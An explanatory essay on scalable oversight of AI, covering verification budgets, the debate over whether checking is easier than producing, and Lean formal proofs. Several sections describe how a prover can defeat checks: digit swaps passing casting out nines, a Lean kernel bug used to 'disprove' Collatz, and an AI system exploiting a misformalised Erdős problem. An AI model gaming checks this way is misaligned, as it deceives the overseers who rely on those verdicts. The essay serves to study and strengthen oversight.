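# Verification budgets and bounded verifiers: when oversight of AI can afford to check

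## What it means for an overseer to afford a check

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it says and does so that people can correct it, train it further or stop it. Most proposals for oversight include a step where somebody checks a claim, such as that a program works or that a summary is accurate. Checking takes time and skill, and an overseer has a limited amount of both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discussed this problem under its now usual name, scalable oversight, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's owners would like to reward it according to how happy a user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the owners use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug scores well on those. Amodei and colleagues proposed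 combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones. As a first experiment, they suggested showing a learning agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts, to see whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with all of them.

### One code change and the vocabulary of checking

Suppose a software company runs an AI agent on its own code. A customer has complained that her old phone stays logged in after she changes her password. The agent receives the complaint, edits four files, runs some tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that somebody has to approve before it becomes part of the product. The pull request comes with a claim that the change fixes the fault and breaks nothing else.

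The agent is the *prover*, which makes a claim or delivers work for checking. The *verifier* does the checking, and may be an engineer, a program that runs tests, or a second AI model. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) applies to AI oversight. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The procedure has *completeness* if the verifier accepts correct claims that come with proper support. It has *soundness* if the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, even when the prover tries to get them accepted.

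Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. An engineer who approves every pull request never rejects a good one, so her review is complete, but it catches no bad ones. Rejecting everything would make her review sound but would also block all the good code. It is hard to achieve both within the overseer's verification budget.

Soundness also differs from a good track record. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong claims that the verifier passes. If forty faulty changes arrive in a month and the engineer approves six of them, the rate is 15%. The rate covers only the faults that arrived, so an engineer who reads every file except the configuration files may keep a low rate for years and still have no soundness against an agent that has learned she skips them.

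The overseer also needs a *specification*, the exact statement that a proof or test should establish. "A password change ends all other sessions" is ambiguous because the phone app keeps its own login record, which may or may not count as a session. A test that covers only browsers can pass while the phone in the original complaint stays logged in.

Fixing the fault herself and comparing results would take the engineer most of a day, but she has twenty minutes. She is a *bounded verifier*, someone with less time, computing power or expertise than she would need to redo the work. Theorists assume this gap from the start. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual assumption as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. The *verification budget* is the total checking effort available, measured in reviewer hours, money, computation or queries.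 She can try to make her share go further by *decomposition*, which means dividing the claim into sub-claims that together determine whether it is true. Here, the sub-claims are that the browser sessions end, that the phone's login ends with them, and that no other part of the product relied on the old behaviour.

To afford a check, then, is to have enough budget to carry it out well enough for the purpose, before the decision falls due.

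### Where training relies on checking

Approval before release is one use of a check. Training is another, and there the verdicts shape what the system does next.

In training from human ratings, people score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred outputs more likely. With automatically verifiable rewards, a program replaces the rater, for instance by running the model's code against tests or comparing its final answer with a known one. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them.

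Chen and colleagues give an example of how much human work a single verdict can take. A developer wants to train a model to write long legal contracts. To produce one training label (a verdict that the training process learns from), a person would have to read every passage of a contract and find each one correct, and training needs many labels. This is why the theory of debate measures human effort in *human-judgement queries*, each of which is one question to a human judge.

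### The argument that oversight is mainly a matter of quantity

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This definition suggests that oversight is hard because a system's actions can have flaws too subtle for any human to see. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris accepts that the subject includes such cases but thinks another kind is more central.

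He argues, roughly, that AI systems will take very many actions, and that people would eventually understand almost any one of them if they investigated it for long enough. But an overseer has to set a budget for each action, and no sensible overseer sets it anywhere near the budget of the whole project. A bad action therefore gets through if it is too subtle to catch in the minutes available, which is a much lower bar than being too subtle for anyone ever to catch. On this view, the purpose of oversight techniques is to get more accurate verdicts from the same amount of human time.

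Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that assessing them would take more than the entire project budget. His argument depends on a forecast that the first dangerous systems will produce few such actions. He makes this forecast because he expects much of the risk to come from early models that are not far above human ability.

A reader of the post raised a different worry, asking what "understanding an action" could mean. If a program solving a maze turns left, there seems to be nothing to understand about the turn apart from the whole route. One reply used the example of a pull request. The reviewer has to know what the change was for and how the surrounding code works, and has to judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, but she does not need to know the best possible change. For the maze, according to the same reply, it is probably enough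 to look at where the program ends up and how long it took. The overseer should therefore check a piece of work with a recognisable purpose, and the size of that piece is partly the overseer's choice.

Others have since come to similar conclusions from the practice of AI development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and predicted that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep pace. (Anthropic adds that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.)

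The clean separation between "too many" and "too hard" is doubtful, however, because the first problem can turn into the second. A reviewer who knows the code and can question its author needs less time than one who has neither advantage. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify a change had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common. One interviewee had stopped giving trusted colleagues a lighter review because he could no longer tell how much of a change they had thought about. Where this happens, reviewers have more checks to do and each check takes longer. The evidence is mixed, though, as the survey found no clear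 change in how much review helps people maintain their understanding of the codebase.

If verdicts are scarce, an overseer may do better with fewer, more accurate ones. Shlegeris raises this possibility for training: if large models learn more from each example, developers might use far fewer labels and spend far more on each. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off on question-answering tasks with two possible verdicts. They priced correct labels at one notional dollar each and labels from a small, error-prone model at ten cents, then trained a larger model with various budgets. With budgets up to $64, buying only cheap labels worked best. At $256 and $512, a mixture gave the highest accuracy, and from $1,024 upwards cheap labels were not worth buying. Mallen and Belrose also found weak evidence that larger models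 need fewer good examples. These results concern average accuracy when bad labels are unintentional errors, and they do not settle how to spend a budget against a prover that is trying to hide one particular flaw from the verifier.

### Too few checks, and checks that come too late

Shlegeris distinguishes two ways a budget can fall short. The overseer may get too few verdicts of the required quality (a *throughput* problem) or get them too late (a *latency* problem). He says latency matters because an agent whose actions could be catastrophic may have to wait idle for review, and because training in which a model learns continuously from its own recent outputs works worse when labels arrive late.

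Hiring more reviewers adds review capacity but may not reduce delay. If a task needs forty approvals and each takes half an hour, the agent waits twenty hours, and more reviewers will not shorten the wait unless they can work on the same approval in parallel. Overseers tend to respond by requiring approval for fewer actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 87% of tool calls (single operations such as running a command or editing a file) had some form of human involvement on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, though it also thinks that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who already grant agents more independence.

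Too little throughput soon causes latency too, because unreviewed work forms a queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems at one company, where the load per reviewer doubled and AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds that maximum, the operator must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

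### Twenty-nine seconds, or 1.6%

A company with 100 reviewers who each spend eight hours a day reviewing has 800 hours, or 2.88 million seconds, of review time a day. If its agents take 100,000 actions a day that need review, each action gets 28.8 seconds on average. In that time, the engineer from the earlier example could read the description of the password change and perhaps skim one of its four files.

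Alternatively, the reviewers can spend half an hour on each action they check, which lets them review 1,600 of the 100,000 actions, or 1.6%. Reviewing every action at that depth would take 6,250 reviewers. In general, with a budget of B hours, N actions and t hours per check, the share checked is B/(N × t), so doubling the time per check halves the share checked.

The example's eight-hour day of reviewing is generous. The median participant in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. The middle of that range, eight hours, is a fifth of the example's weekly total.

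| Time per check | Share checked, 8 hours of review a day | Share checked, 8 hours of review a week |
|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds | all | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| 30 minutes | 1.6% | 0.32% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 0.08% |

The figure of 100,000 actions is not outlandish either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that a single coding agent, Claude Code, produces 2.6 million public code commits (saved changes) a week. That is about 370,000 a day, although they come from many unrelated users.

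Reviewers could skip the half-hour check for most actions and concentrate on the irreversible ones. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same held for the 100,000 actions, 800 would be irreversible, and the reviewers could spend a full hour on each. This would help, but it depends on sorting the actions correctly. Anthropic's own model classified the actions in that sample, and a bounded verifier has to accept or check each "harmless" label. Sorting by reversibility can also miss harm. A code change that opens a security hole is easy to undo, but undoing it does not bring back the data that leaked in the meantime.

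Another reply is to let a model do the reviewing, which replaces reviewer hours with computation and can cover every action. Anthropic reviews proposed changes to its own code this way. In a retrospective analysis, it found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a good result for bugs that had escaped every earlier check, but it also implies a false acceptance rate of about two thirds on that set.

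If the company keeps its human reviewers and chooses to check in depth, it is running an *audit*, a full check of a fraction of claims, chosen at random or deliberately. If the claims are chosen at random, any single bad action has a 98.4% chance of escaping. The audit may still deter a prover that would lose enough if caught, provided the verifier has *commitment*, the ability to bind itself in advance to checks it may later prefer to skip.

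Whether an overseer can afford a check therefore depends on how much work it takes, what it proves, and whether anyone will carry it out. The half hour above was an assumption, and the amount of review needed can vary a good deal between systems that look alike. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A check can also prove less than the overseer thinks. The same paper cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. Finally, people may not check as carefully as they intend to. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least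 half the time their reviews were less thorough than they had wanted.

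## Is checking easier than producing?

A short verification budget would matter much less if checking took only a small fraction of the effort of producing. Many people who work on oversight think it usually does, and their slogan is that verification is easier than generation. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a shopper, who can work out which smartphone she prefers far more easily than she could build one. Few would dispute that, but people use the slogan to support at least four different claims:

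1. Checking a piece of work costs less than producing it.
2. Checking is cheap in absolute terms.
3. Checking stays affordable when the work arrives in bulk.
4. The check holds up against a prover that wants to pass it.

Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to write a code change and half an hour to review it. Reviewing takes her a sixteenth of the time, yet if every review took half an hour, the company in the earlier example could still review only 1.6% of its agents' daily actions. The number of changes that arrive depends on how easily the agent can produce them, not on how long she would take to write them, so an overseer can fall behind simply because production has become easier. Cunningham (2025) warns in *LLM verification* that generating text with language models can damage communication in fields where checking takes a lot of effort. For instance, an editor can no longer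 take a polished manuscript as a sign of months of work when anyone can produce one in an afternoon.

"Checking is easier than producing" can mean three things: that checking takes less effort than producing, that it takes little effort even in bulk, or that it is reliable against a prover optimized to pass. Only the first holds for most ordinary work, and it has real exceptions. The second holds where someone has supplied a mechanical test or machine-checkable evidence. The third holds only where the check leaves no room for a hidden flaw. Much of the disagreement over the slogan comes from people defending one of these claims while their critics attack another.

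### What the theory of NP supports

Part of the slogan's appeal comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a standard example. It is practically impossible to recover two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product alone, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

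NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that is easy to check. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a checking procedure V whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and which meets two conditions for every input x:

- if the true answer is yes, there is some reasonably short string w for which V(x, w) accepts;
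- if the true answer is no, V(x, w) rejects for every w.

The string w is called a *witness*, and in Cook's example it is the pair of primes. The conditions are completeness and soundness in their strictest form, since V makes no mistakes and no choice of w can make it accept a false claim. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in similarly modest time without a witness. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some questions whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

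The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, accepts this but objects to what people infer from it. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory shows that checking can be much easier than solving for such problems, but not how many of the tasks people care about are like that. Even within NP, checking is not always easier, because NP includes every problem in P, and many of those take no longer to solve than to check.

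Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the post, gave the theory slightly more credit. She argued that if the verifier may choose what form a proof takes, checking can never be harder than solving, because the verifier can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. This is correct, but it doesn't help a bounded verifier that lacks the resources to solve the problem.

### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's own counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish. Anyone can write one, such as a single line that prints "hello", but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains how Alan Turing's 1936 result follows by contradiction. If such a procedure existed, call it H, a program could use it as a subroutine. In the simplest version of the argument, this program runs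 H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping for ever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

A verifier who runs a program to find out whether it stops gets an answer only if it does. While the program is still running, she cannot tell whether it will stop later.

A reply in the same thread, probably by Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, compared the example to a pile of sand. A person can make a pile more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches, but checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". A customer who receives the borderline pile can ask for a taller one instead of settling the question. Likewise, if she orders a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in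 arithmetic, which halts only if arithmetic is inconsistent, she can send it back and ask for another.

This is a good reply for most delegated work. A verifier who may reject whatever she cannot follow has to judge only the clear cases, and another commenter pointed out that programs with no loops or recursive calls are very clear. Her checking is less complete as a result, since she will also reject correct work that she does not understand. The policy makes sense when a clearer version exists and the prover can produce it without much extra effort.

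How hard a check is depends partly on what evidence the verifier can demand. One commenter suggested numbers that are the product of exactly two primes as a neater counterexample than halting to the claim that checking is easier than producing. Producing such a number is easy, because anybody can pick two primes and multiply them. Recognising one from the product alone is very hard when the primes are large. But the producer knows the two primes, so the verifier can ask for them as a witness, which makes the check easy again.

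In one formal result, checking is easier than producing but still hard. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, compare finding true statements about a program's behaviour with checking supplied statements. They show that finding is harder in a precise sense, but they also prove a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks. Rice's theorem is the classic result that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do.

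### Fridges and contracted code

Leike grants some exceptions. Encrypting a message, he says, is much easier than breaking the encryption. He cares about whether the exceptions include the things people want from AI. Wentworth later gave everyday examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which sets out what he takes to be his main disagreement with Christiano.

Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, in some sense. Wentworth himself believes nearly the opposite. He gives the example of things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. If he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he thinks he would usually find that it was bad in some way he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers do not notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to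 fix them. He expects that when people delegate alignment research to AI systems, the work will also have flaws that its users do not know to look for.

In the discussion below the post, he considers buying a new fridge. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write down a test for that. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was the best, he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. He also imagines outsourcing part of an app and getting back a large chunk of C code. He would need to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it is free of security holes. Formal verification tools are supposed to check both, but he says that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

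A commenter on the same post noted that NP is a strange way to think about the fridge. A count of the solutions to a large logical formula is probably hard to check too, but trying every combination and counting would work if there were enough time, so a faster computer would help. Nobody can describe a method for checking the fridge, because the buyer lacks a specification, and more checking effort can't make up for that.

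Several commenters objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. His examples are evidence against "checking is easy", but the slogan says that checking is *easier* than producing. One commenter did not much care whether buyers miss a refrigerator's flaws, unless Wentworth also meant to argue that building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them, which he plainly does not. Leike's point about shopping and Wentworth's about refrigerators can both be right, since choosing an appliance is far less work than manufacturing one and people still choose badly.

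Commenters also disputed how Christiano's view was described. One denied that he thinks verification is generally easy and gave the example of hiring, where Christiano considers it hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Christiano called fellow alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people could not verify crucial contributions from AI systems probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in his experience of research and development, verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain. When a reader asked for examples from different fields, he replied that he thought this was true essentially all the time but had worked in only a few fields himself.

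So Wentworth's summary overstates the view. But Christiano also draws a conclusion about what people can verify, and that doesn't follow just from checking being easier than producing. If a project would take its overseers a thousand years, a check that takes a hundredth of the effort would still take them ten years, which is too long. His conclusion requires the check to fit the time and skill available, and finding out whether it does for research requires studying research itself, because complexity theory can't settle it.

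Wentworth also replied that if a system must have some property to be safe, and nobody can check for that property, then people cannot delegate the system's design, however many other properties are easy to check. His candidates for such a property include the absence of strategic deception. He added that people can readily outsource whatever is easy to check, which leaves the hard-to-check parts as the bottleneck. The distinction between "easy" and "easier" does not answer this argument. Showing that partial checks catch enough could answer it, but the two sides disagree about whether they do.

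Another participant doubted that checking is reliably easier or harder than producing, even within one job. He gets lost when a colleague takes over the next step of his coding, and would rather have done it himself, but he can usually review a colleague's complete change much faster than he could have built it. It is again hard to judge whether the feature was the right one to build without knowing the plan for the entire project.

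### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that training AI on a task gets easier in proportion to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His reasoning is that reinforcement learning, which trains AI on scored attempts, goes faster when the scores are quick and accurate. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and the table applies them to three of his examples.

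| Property | Sudoku | Adding two 900-digit numbers | The factual claims in an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | For many claims, though not all |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Yes, by computer | No |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many fact-checkers |
| Low noise: the verdict tracks real quality closely | Yes | Yes | Less so, as sources conflict and checkers err |
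| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Partly, by counting broken rules | Partly, by counting wrong digits | Partly, by counting false claims |

A Sudoku puzzle is easier to check than to solve. Solving it may mean trying many candidates, but checking a solution only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once and that the printed digits are unchanged.

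Wei gives addition as a case of near-symmetry, where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. Yet addition does about as well as sudoku on his five properties, because a computer can redo the sum almost instantly. The law therefore depends on how much work a check takes in absolute terms. The asymmetry in the title of his post is neither necessary nor sufficient for the law to apply.

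Checking can take longer than producing. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay did. He also gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

Wei cites benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, as evidence for the law. Most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI systems have solved most of them so far. But he also remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence considerably, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The prediction about easily verified tasks may still be right, but the benchmark record gives little idea of how fast progress falls off as verification gets harder.

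Wei's most useful point for an overseer is that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and good test cases save a reviewer from reading code line by line. If preparation takes F hours and each of N attempts then takes c hours to check, the average time per verdict is F/N + c hours. Forty hours of preparation spread over 10,000 attempts at one problem adds 14.4 seconds to each verdict. For a single pull request, those forty hours would be better spent writing the code. Preparation makes bulk checking practical when the attempts resemble one another, as they do in training, but helps much less with a stream of unrelated tasks.

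It can also change the question. Cunningham lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it fulfils a specification as hard. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that photographs load and messages arrive, but not whether the site is leaking passwords, a problem Wentworth worried about in his contractor's code.

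### A prover that wants to pass

A check that catches most random errors can still fail against a prover who wants to deceive the checker. "Casting out nines", an old shortcut for checking sums, is an example. The checker adds up the digits of each number and keeps the remainder after dividing by nine. If the sum is correct, the remainders of the two numbers being added, themselves added and reduced the same way, match the remainder of the answer. A wrong answer chosen at random passes about one time in nine. But a prover who knows the method can pass every time by swapping two unequal digits in the correct answer, because the swap doesn't change the digits' total.

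Wentworth made a similar point in reply to the pile of sand example. Asking for a clearer case protects the verifier from work that looks doubtful, but a prover optimising against her will look for work that is wrong and seems clear. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost no one would feel competent to review.

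The sand-pile commenter replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write a paper either, and that delegation needs much less. With fraud, for example, a meaningful chance of catching the culprit is enough. This is reasonable where penalties deter and a single failure is survivable, but it means accepting that any given check may not be sound.

The two agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is harder than writing secure software. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while the defender has to look everywhere it could be. The proposed remedy was to apply the slogan to the search for flaws as well. A flaw is hard to find, but once found it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. An overseer could therefore have other AI systems search for flaws and check only what they report.

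An attack that works proves that a program has a hole, so in the language of NP it is a witness for that claim. No single example can prove that the program has no holes, because that claim covers every possible input. The class co-NP contains questions where a "no" has a short witness but a "yes" may not. Another commenter suggested that checking a plan for hidden messages is closer to co-NP than to NP, since seeing a harmless plan does not make it easy to tell that nothing is hidden in it.

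The defender of the slogan asked for a counterexample: a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once explained. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common. He added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that jurors can fail to recognise a flaw in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer exposes it. A third commenter thought unclear instructions to jurors were a more likely cause. The defender answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and that in software a working attack proves the flaw is real. This makes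 the disagreement testable, at least for code. The contest results are encouraging but limited, because the entries are much shorter than real systems.

One reader of the thread wondered how the process is supposed to end, even if every reported flaw is easy to confirm. The AI reports a problem, people fix it, and they ask again. At some point the AI reports nothing, and the overseer has to decide whether the program is safe. The lack of reports is good evidence of safety only if the AI could have found any remaining flaws and would have reported them.

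## Formal proof: cheap to check, costly to state

An AI that reports no further flaws in a program may have missed or withheld some. A formal proof, by contrast, applies to every case the claim covers, including inputs that no reviewer thought to try. People write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that takes a statement and a proof in an exact formal language and checks every step. Cunningham counts the soundness of a formalised proof as easy to verify, and that of a human-written proof as hard to verify. Most of the work comes before the check, when somebody has to turn the claim into a formal statement and build the proof.

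### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that OpenAI has used for its AI-written mathematics. This is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The second line is the *proof term*, an expression that serves as the evidence. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that a programmer can read a theorem as a function, with the hypotheses as its inputs, the conclusion as its output type, and the proof as its body.

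The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks the term as follows:

1. The input `h` is a pair that holds evidence for p and evidence for q.
2. `h.2` takes out the second part, so it is evidence for q.
3. `h.1` takes out the first part, so it is evidence for p.
4. The angle brackets join the two in that order, which gives evidence for "q and p".
5. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts.

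If the proof had been `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the kernel would have derived "p and q" and rejected the proof because that differs from the statement, even though the theorem itself is true.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that construct the terms, or ask an AI to write the whole file. The Lean manual describes the kernel as only checking proof terms. Every tactic must produce a term that the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that users can extract a finished proof and check it elsewhere, without trusting the software that helped write it.

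Neither the length of a formal proof nor its origin affects how far an overseer can trust it. The kernel receives a statement and a proof term, and applies the same rules whether a professor or an untrusted model wrote them. A term with a million steps passes only if every step is valid. The proof is a witness, like the pair of primes that shows how a large number factorises, so an overseer can accept it from a system she does not otherwise trust.

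Longer proofs take longer to check. Logicians have shown that for any number B, some provable statement has no proof shorter than B times the statement's length, so a short claim may need an enormous proof. Interactive proofs can let the verifier avoid reading all of it. In practice, the computing time is manageable. One independent checker, written in Lean, can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs only 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel.

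### Axioms and kernel bugs

A Lean proof may also use axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. The short theorem above needs none, but many longer proofs rely on one or more of Lean's three standard axioms. A prover could add a fourth that asserts the desired conclusion, and the kernel would accept a proof deduced from it. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`, but someone has to run it and read the list. A tool called comparator also checks the statement being proved. The overseer writes the statement in her own file, and comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms.

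The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, unsolved for nearly a century, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a fault in how the kernel handled one kind of definition, as the Lean developers explain in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and the developers released a fix within about an hour of his report.

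According to the Lean release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the fault to prove any theorem, even when the overseer used comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share the fault, but Kumar got his proof past it too by exploiting an unrelated bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, points out that many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs.

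An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug like this. But a prover that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find one, so the soundness of the check depends on the kernel's code as well as on the logic. Independent checkers help because the same file then has to pass all of them. Recovery is also unusually easy, since the proofs are files that an overseer can recheck once the developers have repaired the kernel.

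### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a bank asks an AI to write its withdrawal program and to prove that the program never pays out more than an account holds. The AI decides that this means the remaining balance is never below zero. It represents money as whole numbers from zero upwards, which Lean calls `Nat`, and submits this:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
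    0 ≤ balance - amount :=
  Nat.zero_le (balance - amount)
```

Lean correctly accepts the proof. But `Nat` contains no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction on it to stop at zero, and 50 − 80 comes out as 0. A customer with £50 could withdraw £80, leaving her with a recorded balance of zero and the bank £30 short. The theorem would still hold, because it doesn't refer to the withdrawal program and states only that a `Nat` is not negative, which is true of every `Nat`.

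The bank needed a statement about the payment itself. If `pay` is the part of the program that decides how much money to hand over, the requirement is:

```
∀ balance request : Nat, pay balance request ≤ balance
```

For a program that hands over whatever the customer requests, this statement is false, since 80 is more than 50, so a sound kernel will not accept any proof of it. Both versions look like reasonable translations of the same English sentence. A Lean expert would probably notice the problem in the first version quickly, but an overseer who knew banking and not Lean might never notice it. An overseer can guard against this by writing a deliberately bad program and confirming that it violates the specification. The first version fails this test because no program can violate it.

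Mistranslations have already affected AI mathematics. The company Harmonic ran its system Aristotle on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician John Baez reported that Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 that relied on an error in the formalisation. On another Erdős problem, it proved a version that differed from the one in the original paper, and Boris Alexeev, who had run the system, agreed that the original was still open. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search for any acceptable proof will tend to find the easy route when the formal statement is easier than the intended one.

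The Lean manual states the same condition for one of its checking tools, whose result is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning. Confirming this takes a person who understands both, and that person's time comes out of the verification budget. As with Wei's answer keys, one careful statement can serve many proof attempts. Google DeepMind, for instance, keeps a public collection of formalised conjectures that any prover can attempt.

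### What verified software has cost

The standard historical example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (a different sense of the word: the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports the effort required to prove that the system's C code does what its specification says.

| Part of the work on seL4 | Size | Effort |
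|---|---|---|
| Design and code | 8,700 lines of C | 2.2 person-years |
| Top-level specification | 4,900 lines | about 4 person-months |
| Proof, with its tools and libraries | about 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |

Each line of C therefore needed about 23 lines of proof. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could use, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only six person-years. The theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code worked correctly.

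These figures cast some doubt on the idea that writing the specification takes the most work. Wentworth expected that formally stating what he wanted from a piece of code would take at least as much work as writing the code. For seL4, the specification took less than a sixth of the effort of designing and writing the kernel, and the proof took far more effort than either. But seL4 had expert designers and an unusually well-defined job, and anyone who wants to confirm that the theorem means the right thing still has to read 4,900 lines.

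AI is mainly reducing the effort needed to write the proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write code and prove that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, a similar system for Rust code, and 27% in Lean. These results are for 2025 models and don't cover the work of writing the specifications.

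In 2026 ten AI agents working autonomously produced lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used compression library zlib, together with proofs about it. Later testing found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop working, through a part that nobody had written a specification for. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The proofs held up, but a user who took "verified" to mean "free of security holes" would have been wrong. As proofs become easier to produce, overseers have to put more of their effort into deciding what the proofs should cover and what they may assume.

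### Formal proofs of AI mathematics

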